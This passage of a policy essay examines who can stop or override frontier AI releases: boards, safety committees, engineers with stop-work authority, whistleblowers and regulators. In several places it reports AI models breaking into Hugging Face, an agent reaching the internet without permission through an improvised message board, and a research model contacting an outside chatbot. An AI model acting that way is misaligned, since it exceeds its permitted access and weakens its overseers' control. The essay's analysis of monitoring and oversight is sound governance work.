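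| OpenAI (April 2025) | OpenAI staff, sometimes with outside testers | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board; the SSC can delay a release | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Internal teams, sometimes with outside testers | The teams that prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | Not spelled out | Not spelled out |
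| Microsoft (February 2025) | Internal teams, sometimes with outside experts | Staff who document the model's risks and safeguards | Executive officers or their delegates | No specific procedure; general board oversight applies | Microsoft, after review by its Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| Meta (February 2025) | Research and product teams | The same teams, with specialist reviewers | A senior leadership team | Not spelled out | Not spelled out |

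The companies differ most in the last two columns. Anthropic's board has the firmest written power over amendments, and the company used an amendment to drop its promise to pause. OpenAI's board has the firmest written power over individual releases. Neither board has equally clear written power over both, so executives at either company still have another way past a failed gate.

### How the frameworks scored

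In December 2025 Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria based on established risk management principles from safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each company received a percentage on each criterion. Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

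The two governance criteria most relevant here are a dedicated executive risk officer and internal audit. The risk officer is a senior person who manages risk and doesn't also run the business that creates it. The median score on this criterion was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies scored nothing. Internal audit is a team inside the company that checks whether others follow the rules and normally reports to the board. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on this too.

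The scores measure what companies had put in writing, and a firm may have auditors without mentioning them in its AI policy. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. But a board can rely on an internal auditor only if the auditor's mandate covers the AI gates, and most of these companies had published no commitment establishing that. Large banks have both a chief risk officer and internal auditors because their directors can't inspect the loans themselves, and directors of an AI company are hardly better placed to inspect a model.

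### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. A supervisor who knows nothing about the options will usually accept a well-informed subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests roughly coincide, so the subordinate has effective control without the formal right to decide.

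Applied to a gate, the board is the supervisor and management the subordinate. Let E be the probability that the board learns the relevant facts for itself, and α the probability that management's preferred decision is also the one an informed board would choose. Assume for simplicity that management always knows the facts. The board then reverses management only if it is informed and disagrees, which happens with probability

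E(1−α).

It approves a decision that it would have reversed, had it known more, with probability

(1−E)(1−α).

Suppose α is 0.8 and E is 0.1. The board then reverses 2% of decisions and wrongly approves 18%. Anyone who looked only at the record would see that the board agreed with management 98% of the time, and might conclude that management was nearly always right. With the same formal power, a board that was informed half the time would reverse 10% of decisions and wrongly approve 10%.

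Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift real authority toward subordinates, including an overloaded supervisor, an urgent decision, and multiple supervisors who may each leave the checking to the others. A part-time board that receives a long technical report a few days before a launch meets at least the first two conditions. Anthropic could meet the third, because its board and a trust both receive the same report.

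Their model also has a warning for people who want boards to check everything. Management's effort, e, satisfies

(1−E)b = g′(e),

where b is what management gains from getting its way and g is the cost of the effort. The more often an informed board steps in, the less management gains from working out a good proposal. If the cost rises with the square of the effort, for example, then raising E from 0.1 to 0.5 can cut effort from 0.9 to 0.5. This is a real cost when a company wants new ideas from its managers. It is a smaller worry at a safety gate, where the board can make approval depend on good evidence and so give managers a reason to collect it.

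The model also differs from the case of dangerous AI because it assumes that a proposal management likes does the supervisor no serious harm even when it turns out badly, so an uninformed supervisor has little to lose by agreeing. With the losses in the earlier example, an uninformed board should refuse unless it believes the chance of danger is under 5%. Boards that approve because they lack facts are therefore making a mistake, which they could avoid by treating missing information as a reason to wait. That takes some courage, because management will be describing in detail what the company would lose by waiting.

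### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Few boards have had more formal authority than OpenAI's in 2023. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote on its members. On November 17, four directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said in a podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. By her account, the board had the formal right to supervise Altman but no longer trusted him, and he was its main source of information.

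The OpenAI board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

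No gate had blocked a model, so the dispute was not about overriding one. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion. Toner's account puts more weight on safety information. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a board that distrusts the chief executive can't trust the safety briefings either.

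In Aghion and Tirole's model, a supervisor loses control through ignorance. OpenAI's directors also lacked information, but they lost control mainly because they could not replace the people they had to overrule. The staff were loyal to Altman, so the company would not keep working once the board had used its power.

A board is more likely to act if it can postpone a model without having to consider dismissing the chief executive. Dismissal threatens employees' jobs and savings, while delaying one model by a month does not, so employees have much less reason to revolt over a delay. This is an argument for giving boards smaller powers as well as large ones.

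### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI gave its directors such a power the following year. The Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 with Altman as a member. In September the company made it independent under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Its other members then were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board oversee launches and can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed.

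OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, when it reorganized its business, went further. They preserved the committee's authority to require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. Kolter kept a seat on the nonprofit's board and received the right to observe meetings of the company's board, but not a seat on it. He therefore has no duty to the company's investors, which should make it easier for him to say no to a launch.

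The flow of information to directors has changed less. OpenAI arranged for company leadership to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. It also gave the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams, so directors can hear a concern before an executive has summarized it. But directors still learn most of what they know from employees whose careers depend on the executives under review.

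The public does not know whether the committee has ever used its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that it could ask for a release to be delayed until certain safeguards were in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality. If it never has, this could mean that the power is working well because executives fix problems before the committee sees them, or it could equally mean that the committee approves whatever it gets. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, as in the 98% example, though a published yearly count of delays and refusals would help somewhat.

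### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust has more indirect control. When the company described it in 2023, the Trust had five members with no financial stake in Anthropic. It held a special class of stock that entitled it to elect a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. Trustees can therefore shape who reviews the executives, and over a few years that may matter more than any vote on a single model. As a failsafe, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

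The Trust has little formal authority over individual releases. It learns of decisions after the chief executive and the RSO have made them, except under the marginal-risk exception. If it objected to a launch, it would have to persuade the directors or, over time, replace them, and both are too slow to stop a model due out the following week.

The Trust's most useful gains this year have been in access to information. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there. The chosen reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this raises E without changing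 formal authority.

Anthropic has other ways of getting bad news past its executives. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and the board gets critical staff comments along with the final text. The board also gets quarterly updates on reported violations of the policy. If a complaint concerns the RSO, at least one director must receive it directly. A director is more likely to learn of a bad decision through these provisions than through a right to be notified of it, because management can't easily remove the dissent from the record.

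For now, the board can learn from an outside review that it should have objected to a release, but often too late to prevent it. Reviewers may finish a month after the executives have decided, and by then a hosted model could have millions of users. Anthropic has said that it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust carry out theirs, and may later require this.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

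A board's information also depends on how management organizes the people who produce it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models and designed ways to contain them. Its responsibilities had passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the story and argued that no single team now had the whole picture.

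The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. As Constantin noted in an update, the two sides agree that named people within existing teams are responsible for the separate subjects. They disagree about whether this amounts to disbanding the team.

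For the board, the label matters less than whether someone still combines the risk assessments from each subject. A model's risks can be tolerable in biology and in cybersecurity, yet too high overall for the safeguards available. If Jain's office combines the assessments and can take them to the SSC without going through the executives, the directors may have lost little. If each subject leader writes a separate report and leadership combines them, the people who want to launch the model also write the only complete account of its risks. The public dispute did not settle which description is more accurate.

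A company can change how much a committee is able to find out without changing the committee's formal powers. A board that cares about its real authority would want notice before management moves, merges or shrinks the teams that supply its evidence, much as audit committees usually expect a say in who runs internal audit.

### Giving the board its own facts

Outside assessors could supply some of what directors lack. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers a secure on-site environment, conversations with employees, the handling of disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Amodei writes that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. He wants the law to require them across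 the industry, even though they would be checking his own decisions. According to Deutscher, he argued that without them the public will find it hard to trust what AI companies say about safety.

Such assessors would help a board most if they reported to it directly and if the board, rather than management, decided whether to renew their contracts. A small technical staff of the board's own would also help, and it wouldn't need to repeat the evaluations. Two or three people who could read the raw results, ask for a missing test and sit in on the Safety Advisory Group's meetings would probably raise E more than another expert director who attends meetings four times a year.

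The default also matters when directors lack the facts. If a release that failed its gate can go ahead unless the board objects, management benefits from whatever the board doesn't know. If the release needs the board's approval instead, it waits until executives give directors the information they need to decide. Requiring approval for every model would bring back the overload that Aghion and Tirole warned about. Requiring it only for release overrides would be far more manageable, provided that gates block models only occasionally. Executives could still stop anything at once, but would have to tell the board soon afterwards.

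The board also cannot reverse a release once the company has published the model's weights, so it has to decide on those releases before the executives act.

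## The case for engineers and safety staff

A board can reasonably take a day or two to decide on a release, but a model that is already breaking into other systems can do a lot of damage before the directors meet. The engineers running the job or the security staff watching the alerts are usually the first to notice, which is a reason to let them stop a model without asking anyone. In an emergency, they may also need to break a rule to contain it.

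### Stopping without permission

On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who spots a defect can pull a cord, which calls the team leader with a light and a tune. The line stops only if the team leader hasn't dealt with the problem and pulled the cord again by the time the car reaches the end of that work station, usually about a minute later. According to Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case on Toyota's plant in Kentucky, a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and typically only one of those pulls stopped the line. Because most pulls disrupt production very little, workers can act on a mere suspicion.

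The offshore oil industry applies the same idea to physical danger and calls it stop-work authority. Since 2013, US regulations have required offshore operators to let everyone on a facility stop work, without fear of reprisal, when they see an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Whoever receives the order must comply at once. Only the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility can let work resume, and that person must record the decision in writing.

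An AI company could use the same arrangement for training runs and internal tests. Suppose ten people can see signs of trouble in a run, and each has a one-in-five chance of recognizing them and acting. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them stops the run is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%,

compared with 20% if only one of them has the authority. Colleagues influence each other, so the real gain would be smaller, but it would still be large. A right to object achieves much less, as the engineers whom managers overruled before the Challenger launch in 1986 discovered.

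### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted something close to Toyota's system after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), automated alerts now page researchers and security engineers when a model takes a dangerous action. For the most severe alerts, the company expects them to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

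The burden of proof is on whoever wants the run to continue, so an engineer who is still unsure after half an hour doesn't have to convince a manager that the danger is real. The weakness is that a person still has to act. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that OpenAI was working toward shutdowns that need no human decision, but that people still ran the process in early September.

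OpenAI found that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face in July, so a half-hour response would have been fast enough. The response in September, when a research model reached an outside chatbot, is less encouraging. Responders took two and a half hours to stop the job, about five times the half hour the rule allows if the alert belonged to the most severe class.

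The pause is now automatic when a research model reaches the internet, so engineers no longer have to make the decision that took so long in September. They still have to judge alerts whose meaning is less obvious.

### Breaking a rule in an emergency

Sometimes an engineer can't contain a model without breaking a rule. The engineer might need to disconnect a shared cluster that only another team is allowed to touch, or shut down a service that the company has promised to customers. Aviation and nuclear power faced the same problem, and both now have laws on who may break a rule and when.

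A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives the pilot final authority over its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general flight rules, but only as far as the emergency requires. For example, a pilot with smoke in the cabin can leave an assigned altitude without waiting for clearance, but must follow the ordinary rules again once the danger is over. The pilot must send the Federal Aviation Administration a written report of the deviation if it asks for one.

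*Who's the Boss*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, describes a pilot's emergency authority as "permission, in advance, to break the rules". This authority fits much of the case for precommitment, since regulators wrote the exception before any particular pilot was under pressure. They didn't have to list every possible emergency, because the regulation limits what the pilot may do and for how long.

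American nuclear plants had no such exception until 1983. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed one in 1982 because its regulations did not allow a plant to depart from its license under any circumstances, and operators were understandably reluctant to violate the license. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators needed to close off tanks of pressurized water to keep nitrogen out of the reactor core, but the plant's technical specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the need during licensing.

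Under the current rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), a nuclear plant may depart from its license in an emergency if the action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and if no permitted action offering adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure beforehand. The plant must then notify the NRC as soon as practical, and within one hour at most, according to the eCFR.

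The NRC decided not to require its own staff to approve a departure first. There would be no time, and the burden of safety would shift from the plant to the regulator, possibly to an inspector on site who was not qualified to judge. It chose to review each departure afterwards and planned to penalize a plant only if the action was unreasonable in the circumstances. An operator whose sensible choice turns out badly therefore has some protection from being judged in hindsight. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* contains the same emergency power for plants licensed under the NRC's newer reactor rules.

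The senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who can approve a departure. NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft clarification, explained that the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available. Those staff don't need an operator's license or the senior operator's agreement. An AI company should hesitate to copy this, since a senior executive may know less about a training run than the engineer does and have a greater stake in the launch.

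### Which rules staff could break

Nuclear plant operators may break a rule on their own authority to protect the public, but not to avoid an unnecessary shutdown. When there is no emergency and obeying the license would force a shutdown with no benefit to safety, the plant has to ask the regulator not to enforce the requirement. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes the procedure.

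A release override at an AI company usually resembles the request to keep running. In the earlier example, a model fails a hacking test two weeks before launch. Missing the launch would not be an emergency, and waiting would protect the public at least as well as releasing the model. So engineers with an emergency power modeled on the nuclear rule could not use it to approve the release, even if they were sure the model was safe.

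A harder case arises when a blocked model could repair a flaw in hospital software that attackers are already exploiting. The danger is immediate, but staff would first have to consider whether a model that had passed its gate could make the repair. If none could, they might run the blocked model in isolation, only for that repair, and then shut it off. Releasing it to the public would go far beyond what the emergency required.

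Anyone given this power should have to report each use automatically, as nuclear plants do, because reporting on request works only if someone knows to ask. That can work in aviation, where air traffic controllers can often see that an aircraft has left its course, but nobody outside an AI company can see that an engineer has used a blocked model.

### Shares, blind spots and false alarms

Engineers are not neutral, because many of them own shares in their companies. When *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to sell stock to the public, Anthropic's valuation was heading toward $2 trillion and OpenAI was reportedly seeking more than $1 trillion. Unlike a pilot, who may die in the crash after misjudging an emergency, an engineer who lets a dangerous model through will probably bear only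 a tiny part of the harm.

Engineers' shares in the company matter less when they are deciding whether to pause a run, though. Pausing one job for an afternoon hardly affects the company's value, while canceling a major launch might. Shared incentives are therefore a good argument against letting engineers approve releases, but a fairly weak one against letting them pause a run.

Engineers may also fail to see how their evidence fits with everyone else's. In late May 2026, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who responded to a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed. OpenAI has since concluded that it should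 have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

The staff closest to the system noticed the problem first, which supports giving them the power to stop work. One worrying observation is enough to justify a pause. Restarting requires more care, because those staff had not understood what the problem meant, and whoever restarts the work needs to know what the other teams have seen.

With many people able to stop a run, some will stop it for nothing. If 50 people can each do so, and each makes a mistaken stop in one week out of a hundred, the chance of at least one needless stop in a given week is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Whether this is too many depends on what a stop costs. If q is the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that a stop would prevent and C the cost of a needless stop, an engineer should stop the run when

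qH > (1−q)C.

If failing to stop a real danger does 100 units of harm (H) and stopping does 1 (C), it is worth stopping whenever the danger is more than about 1% likely. This policy would be right even though most stops at that level of suspicion would turn out to be unnecessary.

Stopping work across a whole company is more disruptive than pausing one job. OpenAI reported that its pause of reinforcement learning in August came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". An individual engineer should be able to pause the job they are working on, but a halt to all training probably needs a senior decision, unless nobody senior can be reached in time. Companies could also limit disruption as Toyota does, by letting a worried employee summon help at once and stopping the work only if the help doesn't resolve the problem quickly.

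### Protecting the people who stop things

A company can dismiss an employee who becomes inconvenient. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The allegation concerned a leak, but outsiders can struggle to tell leaking from dissent, because a researcher who warns people outside the company often has to reveal something confidential to be believed.

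A company can also break up a team without dismissing anyone. The Next Web counted several such changes at OpenAI, which dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it 20% of the company's computing power. OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. If the power to stop a run belongs to a named team, it disappears with the team, so it is safer to give that power to everyone who works on the run.

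Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives staff some protection. They can report a suspected breach anonymously or by name, and they can choose who receives the report, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the reporter from retaliation and promptly notify the board of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update that added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

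The policy also bars Anthropic from using non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign such clauses or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then abandoned the practice.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives some of these protections legal force. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from punishing covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted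 the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

The act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on training speed and notices something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

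SB 53 and Anthropic's policy protect people who report a danger, but neither gives an employee the right to stop a run. An engineer who pauses an expensive run and turns out to be wrong has no protection comparable to the offshore worker's unless the company chooses to provide it.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often staff use the channels. Anthropic updates its board on reports but has not committed to publishing a count, and the California attorney general's first annual summary of whistleblower reports is not due until 2027. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's 2020 survey of American workers, 86% of those who had seen misconduct said they reported it, and 79% of those who reported it said they suffered retaliation. The figures are self-reported and cover every kind of misconduct, but they suggest that people will use a channel even when it protects them poorly.

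AI company staff have also been willing to speak publicly. Nolan reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The letter is evidence that many employees feel able to express a general concern together, but weaker evidence that one of them would report a manager or stop that manager's run.

### Resignation

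An employee who cannot stop a project and whose warnings nobody acts on can only leave. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually lead people to skip steps in the oversight process.

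Two senior colleagues who stayed, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of what Coxon had written. Anthropic responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy. This only partly answered Coxon, who worried about whether such safeguards would survive competition.

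David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, objected to how the company works day to day. He explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* on October 3. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that the company rushes from launch to launch with too little room for care, and that AI needs the rigor of a nuclear plant. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, Robinson argued that OpenAI's habit of finding problems through use and then improving its guardrails "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable.

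OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety practices. The 30-minute rule is one such improvement, but it also illustrates Robinson's point, because the company adopted it after its models had attacked another firm. The aviation industry also learned much of what it knows from accidents, but that approach is harder to defend if a single failure could be catastrophic.

On October 8, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many left, the effect could be powerful, because these companies depend on a small number of skilled people. OpenAI's staff showed this in 2023, when their threat to leave helped reverse the board's decision to dismiss Altman.

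But resignations can weaken the safeguards that remain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organization, which then loses its most effective critics. In the earlier example, ten watchful employees had an 89% chance of stopping a dangerous run. If five of them resign and nobody equally watchful replaces them, the chance falls to 67%. Bengio's advice therefore makes most sense for people who have little power to stop a run, or who expect managers to ignore them if they try. Someone who can pause a run, and whose managers respect the pause, probably does more good by staying.

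Resigning does not pause a training run either. It works mainly by alerting people outside the company. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by saying he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

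## The case for regulators and governments

Coxon's resignation alarmed millions of people, but none of them had the power to stop a training run. The first argument for giving a public authority that power is that its officials answer, if only indirectly, to the people a model harms. When a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the patients suffer most, while the developer's executives bear little of the loss. Yet the patients own no shares in the developer and sit on none of its committees.

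The legal economist Steven Shavell asked in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when the threat of lawsuits is enough to make a company careful. Lawsuits work better than regulation if the company knows more about the danger than officials do. They work badly if the harm could exceed everything the company owns, or if victims can't find out who caused it. AI developers know far more about their models than any government, which favors leaving decisions to them. But no company could pay for a pandemic, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. For catastrophic risks these two problems probably matter more than the developers' knowledge, since a company that could never pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent it.

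A government can also bind every developer in its territory at once. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because rivals had made no such promise, and a law would have covered at least the American ones.

### What European and state law allows

The European Union has the clearest legal power to take a model off the market. Under *Article 93* of its AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Constantin reported that the Commission has held this power since August 2, 2026.

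A case could begin with an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand documents from the company and, if these aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or hire outside experts to do it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting a measure. If the company offers safeguards against a risk that affects the whole EU, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. Otherwise, it can request the measure.

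Under Article 93, a request for new safeguards must follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern", while a withdrawal only has to be necessary and appropriate. Despite the mild word "request", a company that fails to comply risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies also have the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance law (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*), which normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is urgent.

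Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission stop a model after release. The Act generally doesn't cover research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so the Commission can't use Article 93 to halt a model that is still in training. It also can't use the article to approve a model that failed its developer's own safety gate.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure, and neither lets an official block a model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also follow their own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Overriding a safety gate to release a model may therefore be illegal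 in California if it breaks the company's framework, though $1 million is little to a company worth hundreds of billions. The company can also avoid the penalty by amending the framework first, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. Starting January 1, 2027, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

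### Washington holds back two companies' models

The US federal government went further than either state in June 2026, without a statute written for the purpose. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026).

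Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could use two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), though Commerce let a group of American critical infrastructure operators use Mythos 5 again after two weeks.

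The government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts, as law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users a working cyber weapon. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

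In the last week of June, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which had not yet launched. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of conversations with the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer", and about 20 organizations received the model.

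The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. According to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026), the department cleared a wide release in early July. OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, about two weeks after the limited preview began.

OpenAI's own gate had not required this delay. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explained that Sol, the most powerful version, stayed below the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the components of an attack, but had not put together a complete attack on its own. The government was therefore using a stop power on a model that OpenAI considered ready for a phased release with safeguards.

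### What legal force the request had

The request to OpenAI appears to have had no legal force. The June order was voluntary, and officials had not yet built the review process it called for. OpenAI said it had agreed to the limited preview as a short-term step because this seemed the strongest path to a wide release. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks.

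But OpenAI responded two weeks after the same government had forced a rival's models offline. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) wrote that the industry's real question was how voluntary the review could be after that. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the government had real authority over the launch without clear formal authority.

Even the order to Anthropic rested on uncertain law. The Commerce Department cited its power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The House of Representatives had passed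 a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power. Rozenshtein nevertheless found the legal basis plausible on its face. One of Anthropic's customers asked a court to strike the order down.

CNN's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) reported that companies were confused about which agency was in charge, since one restriction had come from the Commerce Department and the other from the White House. It is much harder for a company to plan for an informal request by phone than for a license, even a strict one.

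### Federal bills and voluntary promises

The federal government has since added more procedures but little law. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pact with the White House on audits and internal controls. Duball described the pact as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

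In December the six labs agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the regulator to approve any advanced model before its release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The SAFE AI Act, from three House members, is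 still a discussion draft.

None of the three would cancel stronger state laws. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), senators were negotiating a different bill in September that would have cancelled those laws in exchange for a federal power to block unsafe models. A narrower House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

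The table covers only the powers that officials had, or had used, by early December 2026.

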